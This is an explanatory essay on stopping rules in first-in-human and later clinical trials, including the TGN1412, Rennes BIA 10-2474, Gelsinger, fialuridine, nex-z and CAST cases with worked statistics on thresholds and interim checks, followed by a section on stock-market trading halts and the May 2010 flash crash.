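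It is less clear whether the investigators ignored a warning that morning. Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, states that the first volunteer was already ill when the last one received the drug. This is possible, since a headache 50 minutes after the first dose would have started at 8:50. But the review cites Suntharalingam and colleagues for the claim, and their paper doesn't record which man fell ill first. The review also describes reactions starting within minutes, which conflicts with the times in their paper.

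A stopping rule based on laboratory tests could not have helped the investigators, because the results would have arrived after the men were harmed. The investigators planned to take blood for cytokine measurements one and four hours after each infusion and send it to an outside laboratory. The other routine blood samples also went off site, and the results were not available while the men were getting worse.

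### The proper interval

The drug made the first man ill, but the dosing schedule determined how many others fell ill after him. The BMJ's headline gives the regulator's conclusion that the drug was to blame and not the study design, which is right only about the first man. Senn (2007) makes this distinction in *Lessons from TGN 1412*. Staggering the doses protects only the people who take the drug after the first volunteer, so a trial has to be acceptable both for each volunteer and in the total harm it may do.

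Senn, a statistician who chaired the Royal Statistical Society's working party, shows how easily people can confuse the average risk in a trial with the risk to those who take the drug. Suppose the drug harms one person in 1,000 and the acceptable risk is one in 2,000. Adding an equal number of volunteers who take a placebo halves the average risk to the acceptable figure, but the people who take the drug are in as much danger as before and the expected number of injuries is the same.

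The working party made 21 recommendations. The central one was to leave a "proper interval" between volunteers, long enough for problems to appear before the next person is treated. The protocol should state the interval and justify it from what is known about the drug. It should also justify the dose steps and state how long each safety-related laboratory result will take to come back. An expert group appointed by the UK government and led by Gordon Duff reached a similar view. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* summarises the group's advice for novel, higher-risk drugs, which was to give the first dose to one person and wait before treating anyone else.

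Waiting between volunteers lengthens a trial, and the working party tried to estimate by how much. With a 24-hour interval, starting twelve volunteers one at a time, six on the drug and six on placebo, adds 11 days to each dose step. Starting them in pairs, with one person in each pair on the drug, adds only five. Pairing still exposes only one person to the drug at a time, but it makes it easier to guess who is on placebo. The London protocol already included a 14-day wait before each increase in dose, so a few more days within each cohort would have been a modest addition.

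### BIA 10-2474

The Portuguese company Bial developed BIA 10-2474, which blocks the enzyme FAAH. Biotrial, another contract research company, began testing it in Rennes in July 2015. *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*, by Bird, Bailey and two colleagues, compares the approved protocol with what investigators and journalists later established. All four had served on the Royal Statistical Society's working party, so they were not neutral about its advice, but most of their criticisms rest on the protocol's wording.

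In the trial's single-dose stage, eight cohorts took between 0.25 and 100 milligrams. Bird and colleagues know of no neurological problems in these cohorts. Only the first cohort had a sentinel pair, who went 24 hours ahead of the others. In each of the other cohorts, all eight volunteers started on the same day, ten minutes apart. In the repeated-dose stage that followed, cohorts took the drug daily for ten days, at 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and finally 50 milligrams.

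The protocol did not specify any of those five repeated doses and left the companies to choose them. It allowed for four cohorts, and up to four more if the volunteers were still tolerating the drug. The ethics committee asked what volunteers would learn about how the companies chose the doses. It received an assurance that they would be told their dose, which does not answer the question. According to a French press report that Bird and colleagues cite, the volunteer who later died had told his partner that the team raised the planned dose from 40 to 50 milligrams because it expected too little effect at 40.

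A French expert committee later questioned why healthy people had taken more than 5 milligrams if the drug worked only by blocking the enzyme FAAH, since that dose already blocked it completely. The companies could have used 5 milligrams as an upper limit, but they had planned to study the drug's effects on the body in the last part of the trial.

They also raised the dose before they had the relevant blood results. Under the protocol, they would consider "available" measurements of how much drug stayed in the blood and for how long. In practice, for the later repeated-dose cohorts, they used results from two cohorts earlier, so they decided to give 50 milligrams a day based on blood results from people who had taken 10. The 50-milligram cohort started only 18 days after the 20-milligram cohort ended, which was too soon for them to take the 20-milligram results into account.

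Those results mattered because a drug can build up in the body. A common expectation is that repeated doses should not produce a higher concentration than single doses have tested, and the highest single dose was 100 milligrams. If half the drug leaves the body each day, 50 milligrams a day builds up towards 100 (50 + 25 + 12.5 + ...). If half takes two days to leave, the same daily dose leads to about 140 milligrams in the body after the fifth dose and eventually about 170. These figures assume that the body absorbs each dose at once and always clears the drug at the same rate. The French committee found that BIA 10-2474 had a long half-life, which grew longer as the dose increased, so the drug could have built up more than a calculation from low doses would predict.

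There had also been a possible warning at 10 milligrams, when two volunteers each had disturbed vision twice. Reports disagree on whether their vision was blurred or double. The companies' safety committee judged that the drug was not responsible and let the next cohort start at 20 milligrams. French journalists later reported that a brain scan of one of the two volunteers had found signs of a stroke that may have happened around the time of the trial. Nobody has shown that the drug caused it. But two of the six people given the new drug at that dose had the same unusual symptom twice, which was a reason to pause until the cause was clearer.

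This judgement exposed a weakness in the stopping rule, which counted only events related to the drug. If a committee attributed a symptom to something else, the symptom did not count. Regulators did not require such committees to be independent at this stage of testing, so the people the rule was meant to restrain could also decide when it applied.

### The sixth dose

The 50-milligram cohort had six volunteers on the drug and two on placebo. Bird and colleagues give this sequence:

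| Date in January 2016 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The cohort takes its first dose |
| 10 | After the fifth dose, one man develops blurred vision, a severe headache, slurred speech and poor coordination, and is in hospital by evening; a second volunteer also has symptoms |
| 11, about 8 a.m. | The other seven volunteers take their sixth dose, five of them the drug and two placebo |
| 11, later | The first man falls into a coma; two more volunteers go to hospital with neurological symptoms; the companies suspend dosing |
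| 12 | Two more volunteers go to hospital with symptoms |
| 13 | The last volunteer on the drug goes to hospital as a precaution |
| 14 | The companies inform the French medicines agency, ANSM |
| 17 | The first man dies |

The investigators had from the evening until about 8 a.m. to decide whether to give the morning's dose, and withholding it would have taken no time. They also had reason to suspect the drug, since published correspondence shows that Biotrial's duty doctor, when sending the man to hospital, asked whether his condition might be related to it. An unexplained neurological illness in a healthy person after five days on a new drug should have been enough to postpone the dose, regardless of the written rule.

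It is much less certain that postponing the sixth dose would have prevented the other injuries. A second volunteer already had symptoms, while one of the five who took the sixth dose never developed any. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essai de Rennes, l'ANSM confirme la toxicité inexpliquée de la molécule* (2016) says that the expert committee, in its final report, pointed to repeated doses far above those needed to block FAAH and to a probable gradual build-up in the brain. On that account, the sixth dose added to the harm by raising each person's total from 250 to 300 milligrams, but some of the harm was probably already under way.

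Sentinel dosing also protects fewer people when symptoms are slow to appear. In this cohort, the first clear symptoms appeared about four days after the first dose. With a new volunteer starting every 24 hours, L/D + 1 gives 4/1 + 1 = 5 people exposed. That interval would not have kept the other volunteers in Rennes from taking the drug, although it would have protected most of the men in London.

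Staggered starts would still have reduced how much of the drug the volunteers took. If six pairs had started a day apart, the people on the drug would have taken five, four, three, two, one and no doses by the time the first man fell ill, for a total of 15 instead of 30. Bird and colleagues recommend several sentinel pairs in some or all cohorts, at intervals of 24 hours or longer, when volunteers may differ greatly in how the drug affects them.

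### Four out of six

The protocol's main stopping rule would not have prevented the sixth dose. Under that rule, the dose should not rise further if at least four people in a cohort had a severe drug-related event of the same kind. Three other rules, covering laboratory abnormalities, vital signs such as blood pressure, and heart tracings, each required at least six affected people, which was everyone in a cohort who was taking the drug. The protocol also described these rules as only a guideline. They applied to raising the dose for the next cohort and did not require anyone to stop dosing the current one.

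Even as a rule about the next cohort, four out of six was very insensitive. Suppose that a dose gives each person an independent chance p of the same severe event. The probability that at least four of six people have it is

15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶.

If p is one half, this comes to 22/64, or 34%. A dose that severely harms half the people who take it would therefore pass the rule about two times in three. The result for a lower threshold is very different:

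| People needed to trigger the rule | Chance of triggering if p = 1/2 | Chance of triggering if p = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 10% |
| 2 | 89% | 65% |
| 1 | 98% | 91% |

The dates in Rennes show the same problem. If each hospital admission with symptoms counts as a severe event of the same kind, there had been one by the end of 10 January, three by the end of the 11th and five by the end of the 12th. The cohort therefore passed the limit of four on 12 January, a day after the companies had suspended dosing. Even a limit of two would not have prevented the sixth dose, which was given before the second admission. Only a rule that stopped dosing after one such event would have prevented it.

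Even a single severe reaction can be strong evidence against a drug, because such reactions are so rare in healthy people on placebo. The Royal Statistical Society's working party applied a standard test to the London results, in which all six men on TGN1412 reacted and neither of the two men on placebo did. The probability of such a split arising by chance is 1 in 28, or about 0.036. This figure understates the evidence against the drug, because the test ignores both how rare the reactions are and how soon they followed the infusions.

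The approved procedure was nonetheless largely within the rules of the time. ANSM's *Summary of conclusions* (2016) records the expert committee's view that the animal studies had met the requirements for human testing. Medical Xpress' *Experts blame 'toxic' drug for deadly French medical trial* (2016) quotes Bernard Bégaud, lead author of the committee's final report, as saying that the rules "generally seem to have been respected". Biotrial also claimed that its design followed regulatory guidance, which, if true, means the guidance was too weak.

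### The revised guideline and the cost of stopping

The European guideline in force during the Rennes trial dated from 2009. It recommended giving the first dose to one person, a practice called sentinel dosing, and then dosing the rest of the cohort one after another, but a gap of ten minutes could meet that recommendation. The European Medicines Agency issued a stricter draft in November 2016 and the final version in 2017. The draft extended sentinel dosing to every cohort and recommended that investigators review all relevant data from one cohort before starting the next. It allowed exceptions for incomplete blood results, which Bird and colleagues thought was still too lenient.

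According to *Practical risk management in early phase clinical trials* (Coates, Täubel and Lorch, 2018), the revised guideline requires stopping rules to be unambiguous and to lead to an immediate stop in dosing. Protocols need separate rules for the individual, the cohort, any increase in dose, the next part of the trial and the trial as a whole. One serious reaction, or two severe ones that are not serious, should normally stop dosing in the cohort. "Severe" describes a reaction's intensity, while "serious" describes its consequences, such as death, a threat to life or a stay in hospital.

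Under this rule, the first man's admission to hospital would have stopped the sixth dose. The investigators would only have had to accept that the drug was a possible cause, not that it was the probable one.

Coates and colleagues, who work at a commercial trial unit in London, published a one-page table of rules they had used in UK-approved trials. The investigators first decide whether the affected person can continue, then whether the rest of the cohort can, and then whether the trial can move to higher doses or new parts. The table counts people instead of symptoms, because one complaint from each of three volunteers is better evidence about the drug than three complaints from one. The investigators suspend the cohort's dosing when three people have moderate reactions in the same organ system or four people have them in total. If the reactions show no sign of subsiding, two people are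 enough. To restart, the investigators must amend the protocol and obtain the regulator's approval, so the team that wants to continue cannot decide alone that it is safe to do so.

These rules might not have stopped the Rennes trial at 10 milligrams, because two people with visual symptoms would have been one short of the limit if the symptoms were moderate and went away. Trials have also kept the structure that worried Bird and colleagues, in which one protocol with one approval covers many stages. Coates and colleagues wrote in 2018 that current practice favoured this structure to save time and money. Bird and colleagues want regulators to approve the stages separately, so that somebody outside the company sees the single-dose results before repeated dosing begins.

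The objection to stricter rules is that they slow trials down and stop some unnecessarily, but the delay from sentinel dosing is fairly small. One extra day for each of the 13 single-dose and repeated-dose cohorts in Rennes would have added less than two weeks to a programme that had already run for six months. Waiting for complete blood results before every dose increase would have taken longer but would have given the safety committee much better information.

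The rate of false alarms depends on how common the event is without the drug. Suppose each volunteer has a 1% chance of a severe event that the drug did not cause but the investigators cannot rule out. In a trial with ten cohorts of six people on the drug, a rule that stops after one such event would halt the trial needlessly 45% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). Requiring two in the same cohort would reduce that to about 1.5%. This low rate supports the guideline's threshold of two for severe reactions, which is also far more sensitive than a threshold of four.

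Milder symptoms need a higher threshold. If each person has a 10% chance of a moderate headache from a cause other than the drug, a limit of two would needlessly stop 11% of cohorts, while a limit of three would stop fewer than 2%. For a painkiller related to opioids, investigators expect nausea and dizziness. Coates and colleagues recommend listing such effects in advance, with a maximum acceptable severity, so that they don't count towards the limit.

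The rule about a single serious reaction is harder to adjust. Coates and colleagues point out that a volunteer with a moderate complaint may spend a night in hospital because no senior doctor is available, then leave without treatment. The stay means the reaction is classified as serious, which can halt the trial. They have used rules, approved by UK regulators, that let a cohort continue after one such moderate case. They have a commercial interest in keeping trials going, but the problem they describe is real. The exemption is reasonable once doctors know that the complaint was minor, but in Rennes the doctor who sent the first man to hospital was still asking whether the drug had caused his illness.

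## Trials where the limit was ignored or the harm came late

The main stopping rule in Rennes took effect only after four people had the same severe reaction. In the late 1990s, a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania had a rule that required it to stop after one severe reaction. Several volunteers had reactions severe enough to trigger the rule, but the trial continued, and in September 1999 the treatment killed Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer.

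### Jesse Gelsinger

Gelsinger had a partial form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. James Wilson, who directed the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, and his colleagues were testing a disabled cold virus that carried a working copy of the missing gene into the liver. *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (Wilson, 2009) describes a plan for six cohorts of three volunteers, with the dose rising about threefold from one cohort to the next, so the highest dose was about 300 times the lowest.

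The protocol graded side effects. For liver enzymes, which leak into the blood from injured liver cells, Grade I meant up to twice the normal maximum, Grade II about 3.5 times, and Grade III 5.5 times or more. If two volunteers had Grade II reactions, the trial would pause until the investigators, two hospital ethics boards and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted an explanation. A single Grade III reaction would halt it.

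In a notice to Wilson, the FDA (2002) identified two volunteers whose Grade III rises in liver enzymes should have halted the trial. The protocol listed such rises as grounds for stopping. An earlier letter, the FDA's *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000), lists five volunteers with unexplained Grade III reactions. Two had liver reactions, one of whom also had severe anaemia, and three had high fevers. According to the letter, all four people in the fourth cohort had Grade III rises in liver enzymes, although the FDA accepted that some volunteers' medical histories could account for their reactions.

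The trial continued partly because the limit had become negotiable. Wilson discussed some of the Grade III reactions with the FDA, and the agency acknowledged in 2000 that it had let him enrol one more volunteer after each report. His team then sent in a report and moved to the fifth cohort without the conversation and verbal permission that had preceded every earlier dose increase. The consent form had told volunteers that these discussions would take place. In 1998 the team had also revised the protocol section containing the stopping rule without submitting the new version to the FDA, so the agency and the investigators were working from different versions.

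The ethics boards could not enforce the rule because they did not know that anyone had passed the limit. One volunteer had a Grade III liver reaction on 25 June 1998. Four days later, by the FDA's dating, Wilson wrote to one of the boards that there had been no significant treatment-related toxicities, and in August he told the other board the same. An attached table covered only the first 48 hours after each infusion, although a liver reaction could take four days to reach Grade III. In August 1999 he reported that all participants had remained well, although six had had Grade III reactions since the previous report.

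Ten years later, Wilson attributed what happened mostly to an overstretched team. The protocol went through four revisions, some with as many as 54 changes, and one research nurse might oversee three gene-therapy trials. The team made decisions in meetings, which he thought had weakened each person's sense of responsibility. He also held stock in Genovo, a gene-therapy company whose value might have risen if the trial succeeded. He had at first dismissed the idea that this was a conflict of interest, but came to think nobody could convincingly rule out its influence.

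The investigators' replies at the time were more defensive. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Govt suspends U gene therapy research* (2000), Wilson maintained that he and his colleagues could have done nothing to prevent the death. In its formal response that February, summarised in University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Institute for Human Gene Therapy Responds to FDA* (2000), the institute admitted that data on two volunteers' reactions had reached the FDA in January 1999 instead of the previous October and November, and that it should have discussed them with the agency before continuing. But it pointed out that the FDA had held the complete reports for more than six months when the agency approved the sixth cohort, which included Gelsinger.

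BioCentury's *FDA blisters U Penn researchers* (2000) reported that the FDA rejected this response completely. In his next letter, Wilson wrote that the institute disagreed with some of the accusations but would not list which, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Wilson lays out plan in response to FDA* (2000). In 2001 he argued that later annual reports had given an ethics board the correct data. The FDA answered that the board had relied on misleading information for the intervening year while it considered whether the dose should keep rising. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Wilson’s explanation rejected* adds that the researchers acknowledged lapses but denied that these had contributed to the death. They eventually settled with the government without admitting wrongdoing. In 2009 Wilson called the failures to comply inexcusable and accepted full responsibility for them.

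The institute had a point about the FDA, which knew about the liver reactions and still allowed a higher dose. But this does not excuse the reports to the ethics boards, whose job was to check the decision independently.

Obeying the rule would have delayed Gelsinger's infusion, but it might not have saved him. The investigators and regulators would have reviewed the earlier reactions and might then have let the trial resume. Those reactions were mostly short-lived, and the previous volunteer, who received the same dose, had only a fever, flu-like symptoms and some temporary laboratory abnormalities. Gelsinger's immune response caused inflammation throughout his body, and he died 98 hours after the infusion.

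Two other limits should have kept him out that day. His ammonia readings shortly before the infusion were 114 and 91 micromoles, while the protocol required less than 70. Wilson had also agreed with the FDA that a man could only be the third member of a cohort, because men with the disorder might be more fragile. Gelsinger was the second member of his. The institute replied that no evidence linked either his ammonia level or his sex to his death. Even if that is true, investigators set such limits because they can't know in advance which volunteers will react badly.

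### Fialuridine

A stopping rule works best when the harm appears soon after the dose and fades once dosing stops. Neither was true of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that the US National Institutes of Health tested in 1993. McKenzie and colleagues reported in 1995 that they gave it to 15 patients for a planned 24 weeks. In the 13th week, one patient suddenly developed liver failure and a dangerous build-up of lactic acid in the blood, and the investigators stopped the drug for everyone.

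Patients continued to get worse after their last dose. Seven of the 15 had severe liver damage. Five of them died, and two survived after liver transplants. Three more patients had mild damage. Attarwala writes that seven others fell ill after the first patient, but the trial's total of seven includes the first patient.

Fialuridine resembles one of the building blocks of DNA and was meant to disrupt the virus's copying of its DNA. Attarwala explains that it also enters the patient's DNA, including the DNA of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. A cell can function for a while on its existing mitochondria, which would explain why patients seemed well for weeks. Stopping the tablets did not remove the drug already in their DNA.

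The investigators examined patients every week or two, but the usual measurements were poor at detecting this kind of damage. Liver enzymes rise mainly when liver cells die. Fialuridine left most of the cells alive but filled with fat and short of energy, so a patient could be close to liver failure without a large rise. Hepatitis B also raises these enzymes, and doctors expect a temporary increase when a treatment starts to work, because the immune system attacks infected cells. A rise could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the disease or even a sign that the treatment was working. Measuring the virus in the blood would not reveal the damage either, because the amount falls when such a drug works, even if the drug is also harming the liver.

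Earlier tests had been too short. In a pilot study, 43 patients took fialuridine for two or four weeks, and researchers initially found no sign of liver damage. Several animal species had tolerated doses a hundred times the human dose. After the deaths, researchers gave the drug to woodchucks infected with a similar virus. The virus declined during the first eight weeks, but at about the 12th week the animals began to lose weight and show mitochondrial damage, close to the point in treatment when the first patient fell ill.

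Staggering the doses would have been impractical, because starting all 15 patients 13 weeks apart would have taken 182 weeks (14 × 13), or three and a half years. The investigators could have started one or two sentinel patients several months before the rest, or first run a longer animal study in a species that reacts as people do. When harm takes this long to appear, most of the protection has to come from work done before the trial or from better measurement during it.

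### A treatment nobody can withdraw

Patients could stop taking fialuridine, but one infusion of the gene-editing treatment nex-z may last for life. Nex-z, from the US company Intellia Therapeutics, uses CRISPR to switch off a gene in the liver. It is meant to treat transthyretin amyloidosis, a disease in which a misshapen protein forms clumps that damage the heart, the nerves or both. Intellia was testing it in two large trials, MAGNITUDE and MAGNITUDE-2, when a patient in the first had a severe liver reaction in October 2025.

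This time the limit worked as planned. The patient's liver enzymes had reached Grade 4, and bilirubin, a waste product that a healthy liver removes, had also risen. In a March announcement, Intellia Therapeutics (2026) confirmed that the reaction met the protocol's criteria for pausing and that the FDA placed both trials on hold on 29 October.

AABB's *FDA Places Clinical Hold on Intellia’s Gene Therapy Trials Following Patient Hospitalization* (2025) reported that by then more than 650 people had enrolled in MAGNITUDE and 47 in MAGNITUDE-2, and that the company estimated 450 had received nex-z. The estimate fits the trials' design, in which two thirds of the patients in the larger trial and half of those in the smaller one receive the drug (650 × ⅔ + 47 × ½ ≈ 457). The pause protected people who had not yet had the infusion, but doctors could only watch the roughly 450 who had for a reaction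 and treat it.

A rare reaction often appears only after many people have received a treatment. If nex-z causes such a reaction in one patient in 450, the chance of seeing at least one case among the first 100 patients is only about 20% (1 − (449/450)¹⁰⁰). A smaller early trial could easily have missed it, however good its stopping rules were.

Intellia announced in November 2025 that the patient, a man in his 80s, had died. His severe liver reaction is undisputed, but accounts of the cause of death conflict. Fierce Biotech's *FDA fully releases clinical hold on Intellia CRISPR gene therapy trials* states that the liver toxicity later led to his death. Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA releases hold on second of Intellia’s ATTR-CM gene therapy trials* reports that Intellia's chief executive, John Leonard, said an investigation had attributed the death to an infection unrelated to the liver reaction.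 Leonard had access to the investigation but also an interest in its result, so his account needs independent confirmation.

The FDA lifted its hold on MAGNITUDE-2 in January 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA Lifts One of Two Clinical Holds on Intellia’s ATTR Gene Editing*. It had lifted the hold on MAGNITUDE by 2 March. Intellia agreed to test patients' livers more closely, advise doctors on short courses of steroids if enzymes rose soon after the infusion, and exclude people with certain liver abnormalities. It also excluded people with severe or recently unstable heart disease from MAGNITUDE. Analysts quoted by Fierce Biotech called the changes modest and noted that the cause of the liver damage was still unknown.

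In August, after analysing more than 600 patient samples, Intellia Therapeutics (2026) reported that the highest rises in liver enzymes had occurred in people with one particular variant of an immune-system gene. If the link holds up, doctors could identify the people at greatest risk before giving them a treatment that cannot be reversed. In its November update, Intellia Therapeutics (2026) said that it had begun giving investigators the results of this genetic test. Nex-z remained experimental. MAGNITUDE-2 had enrolled all its patients, and MAGNITUDE was still recruiting towards its target of about 1,200.

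Other gene therapies have the same problem. *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy* (Alvarado, 2026) reports that the FDA halted testing of a treatment for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease, for the second time in a year. Investigators had found masses on the spines of five patients who had already received it.

### CAST and the independent committee

Unlike the liver reaction in MAGNITUDE, a death from heart disease in someone who has recently had a heart attack is not unusual enough to raise suspicion by itself. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors. Those with many extra beats die more often, so doctors reasoned that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths, and many already prescribed the drugs for this purpose.

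Before entering the main comparison, each patient tried the drugs until one of them suppressed the extra beats. The investigators then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. Judged by heart rhythm alone, the treatment was therefore working for everyone who received it. The preliminary report on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, published in August 1989, gave these results after an average of ten months:

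| Group | Patients | Deaths from any cause | Deaths or cardiac arrests due to irregular rhythms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 730 | 56 (7.7%) | 33 (4.5%) |
| Placebo | 725 | 22 (3.0%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 22 people who took them, but the doctors treating these patients could not detect the harm. A doctor with 25 patients on the drugs and 25 on placebo would have had, on average, about two deaths in the drug group and one in the placebo group, a difference too small to alarm anyone. The doctors also didn't know which patients were taking a drug, because knowing might have influenced how they treated them.

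An independent monitoring committee usually consists of doctors and statisticians who have no part in running the trial and nothing to gain from its success. At intervals it receives the results for each group, which the investigators do not see, and recommends whether to continue. CAST's committee met in April 1989 and recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. The US government institute that paid for the trial agreed, and the investigators took patients off both drugs. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until 1991, when it also proved to increase deaths soon after patients started taking it.

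CAST had several advantages over the other trials. Deaths are easy to count, a placebo group showed how many to expect, and patients could stop taking the tablets. Withdrawing the drugs protected everyone still taking them, including patients outside the trial whose doctors took notice. According to the final report in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

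The committee also meant that the people who wanted to continue the trial did not decide whether to stop it. In Gelsinger's trial, the ethics boards and the FDA had the authority to intervene but depended on Wilson's team for information. A monitoring committee needs its own access to the data, not a summary from the investigators. In a letter to another sponsor, the FDA said the sponsor was responsible for having a safety committee that reviews the data and makes decisions about halting rules.

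### Why repeated checks need higher limits

Each time a committee checks a trial's results, it could stop the trial because of a difference that arose by chance. Trials often summarise the difference between two groups as a number called z, which is the difference divided by the amount it would typically vary by chance. If a drug has no effect, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 5% of the time, so a trial that uses 1.96 as its limit and checks its results once, at the end, has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

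If a trial checks its results five times and stops whenever z passes 1.96 in either direction, the false-positive rate rises to about 14%. Five independent checks would give 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), but these checks are related because each one includes all the earlier patients. The 14% figure assumes that equal amounts of new data arrive between checks.

In 1979, the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that start very high and fall as data accumulate. For check number k out of five, the limit is

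2.04 × √(5/k).

At the first check this is 2.04 × √5 ≈ 4.56. The table compares it with a fixed limit of 1.96.

| Check | Share of the data | False-alarm rate so far with 1.96 | O'Brien-Fleming limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 4.56 |
| 2 | 40% | 8% | 3.23 |
| 3 | 60% | 11% | 2.63 |
| 4 | 80% | 13% | 2.28 |
| 5 | 100% | 14% | 2.04 |

The O'Brien-Fleming limits keep the false-alarm rate over all five checks at 5%. Early results have to be extremely strong to stop the trial, while the final limit is only slightly higher than 1.96. An older method by Stuart Pocock uses the same limit, about 2.41, at every check. This makes stopping early easier, but a trial that runs to the end needs a stronger result to show that the drug works.

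For two equal-sized groups in which deaths are fairly rare, z is roughly the difference in deaths divided by the square root of total deaths. The preliminary CAST figures give (56 − 22)/√78 ≈ 3.8. Under a plan with five checks, this value would pass the limit at the second check but not at the first. CAST had its own limits, so the comparison only indicates how strong the evidence was.

### A lower bar for harm

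The O'Brien-Fleming limits can be too strict when the drug appears to be killing people, because few doctors would want to keep giving it until the deaths passed the limit. If 22 patients have died by the first check, z passes 4.56 only if all 22 were taking the drug and none the placebo. A split of 21 to 1 gives a z of 4.3. With a limit of 1.96, a split of 16 to 6 would be enough.

Many trials therefore set a lower limit for stopping because of harm than for stopping because of benefit. Proof of benefit has to persuade regulators and doctors who may prescribe the drug for decades, and early results tend to exaggerate how well it works. Stopping early for benefit also means collecting no more data on side effects. A committee that sees signs of harm only has to judge that the possible benefit no longer justifies the risk to the people taking the drug, which does not require proof that the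 drug is dangerous.

A low limit causes more false alarms. If a committee checks five times and stops for harm whenever z passes 1.96 in the harmful direction, it will stop about 7% of trials of drugs that have no effect on the outcome. If it applies the same rule to ten unrelated side effects, it will stop about half of trials of drugs that affect none of them (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52), and patients might lose useful drugs. A low limit is therefore easier to justify for deaths than for a long list of laboratory results.

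There is also an argument for waiting a little longer when the results point to harm, because doctors who already believe in a drug may dismiss a weak result against it and keep prescribing it outside the trial. This mattered in CAST because the drugs were widely used, but volunteers in a trial have not agreed to keep taking a dangerous drug to convince other people's doctors. Committees therefore generally treat statistical limits as advice, and also consider how severe the harm is, whether it fits what is known about the drug and whether patients have other treatments.

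The CAST investigators had planned to test only whether the drugs reduced deaths, since hardly anyone expected the drugs to increase them. The committee added a limit for harm before it saw any results.

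## Trading halts and the Knight Capital loss

Exchanges use software to halt trading automatically when prices pass a limit, because a stock market can lose 5% of its value in under five minutes, whereas a clinical trial's monitoring committee can take days to decide whether to stop. During a halt, people have a few minutes to find out what happened and decide which of their orders they still want. The 737 MAX pilots, by contrast, had to understand the fault before they could stop it.

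Exchanges can work this way because a closed market is a tolerable safe state. A halt hurts anyone who urgently needs to sell shares for cash, but nobody has to control the market while it is closed. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 because one of its systems had no adequate automatic halt. Halts can also do harm, as they did in the US in 2015 and probably in China in 2016.

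### Index limits and price bands

US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The two shorter halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. All three thresholds are fixed limits of the kind Manheim described, set without a model of the market.

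Price bands limit how fast the price of a single security can move, unlike the index limits, which restrict how far the whole market can fall in a day. The exchanges average the security's price over the previous five minutes and block any trade too far from that average. The band is usually 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others. A share with an average price of $50 and a 5% band can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If the cheapest offer stays at the bottom of the band for 15 seconds and nobody takes it, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The average moves with the price, so a share can lose half its value over an afternoon without a pause.

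Both sets of rules took their present form after a market crash on 6 May 2010. Exchanges began testing halts for single shares that June, and regulators approved the price bands and new market-wide limits on 31 May 2012, according to *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Exchanges phased in the bands during 2013, and SEC economists describe them as more finely calibrated than the first halts. The bands block extreme trades, whereas a halt that follows such a trade comes too late to help whoever made it.

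### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

The crash of May 6, 2010 began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Share prices were already down about 4% that afternoon. The main account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the futures and stock market regulators.

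| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls by more than 5% |
| 2:45:28 | CME's software pauses trading in the E-mini for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| about 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| about 3:00 | Most shares have returned to normal prices |

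The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In the last 14 seconds before the pause, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. By then, the total value of waiting buy orders had dropped to less than 1% of its level that morning.

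CME's software checks for chain reactions among stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If the chain would push the price too far, the software pauses trading before carrying out the orders.

CME Group (2010) claimed that the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME had an interest in that conclusion, but some of the evidence supports it. The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or 2,700 a minute. After the pause, it sold the other 40,000 in less than six minutes, or roughly 7,000 a minute, yet the price rose. The price therefore recovered because buyers had returned, not because the program had run out of contracts to sell, and the pause is a plausible reason for their return.

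One episode can't prove that the pause was the main reason prices recovered, because a pause of this kind occurs only after an extreme fall, and some extreme falls reverse by themselves. Five seconds is enough time for trading programs to adjust their orders, but probably not for many people to reconsider theirs. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds could be too short after major news.

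The pause did not protect individual shares. Some kept falling after the E-mini began to recover, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their earlier prices. Some shares sold for a penny to trading firms that had posted stub quotes, placeholder orders at absurd prices that met their obligation to quote a price. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

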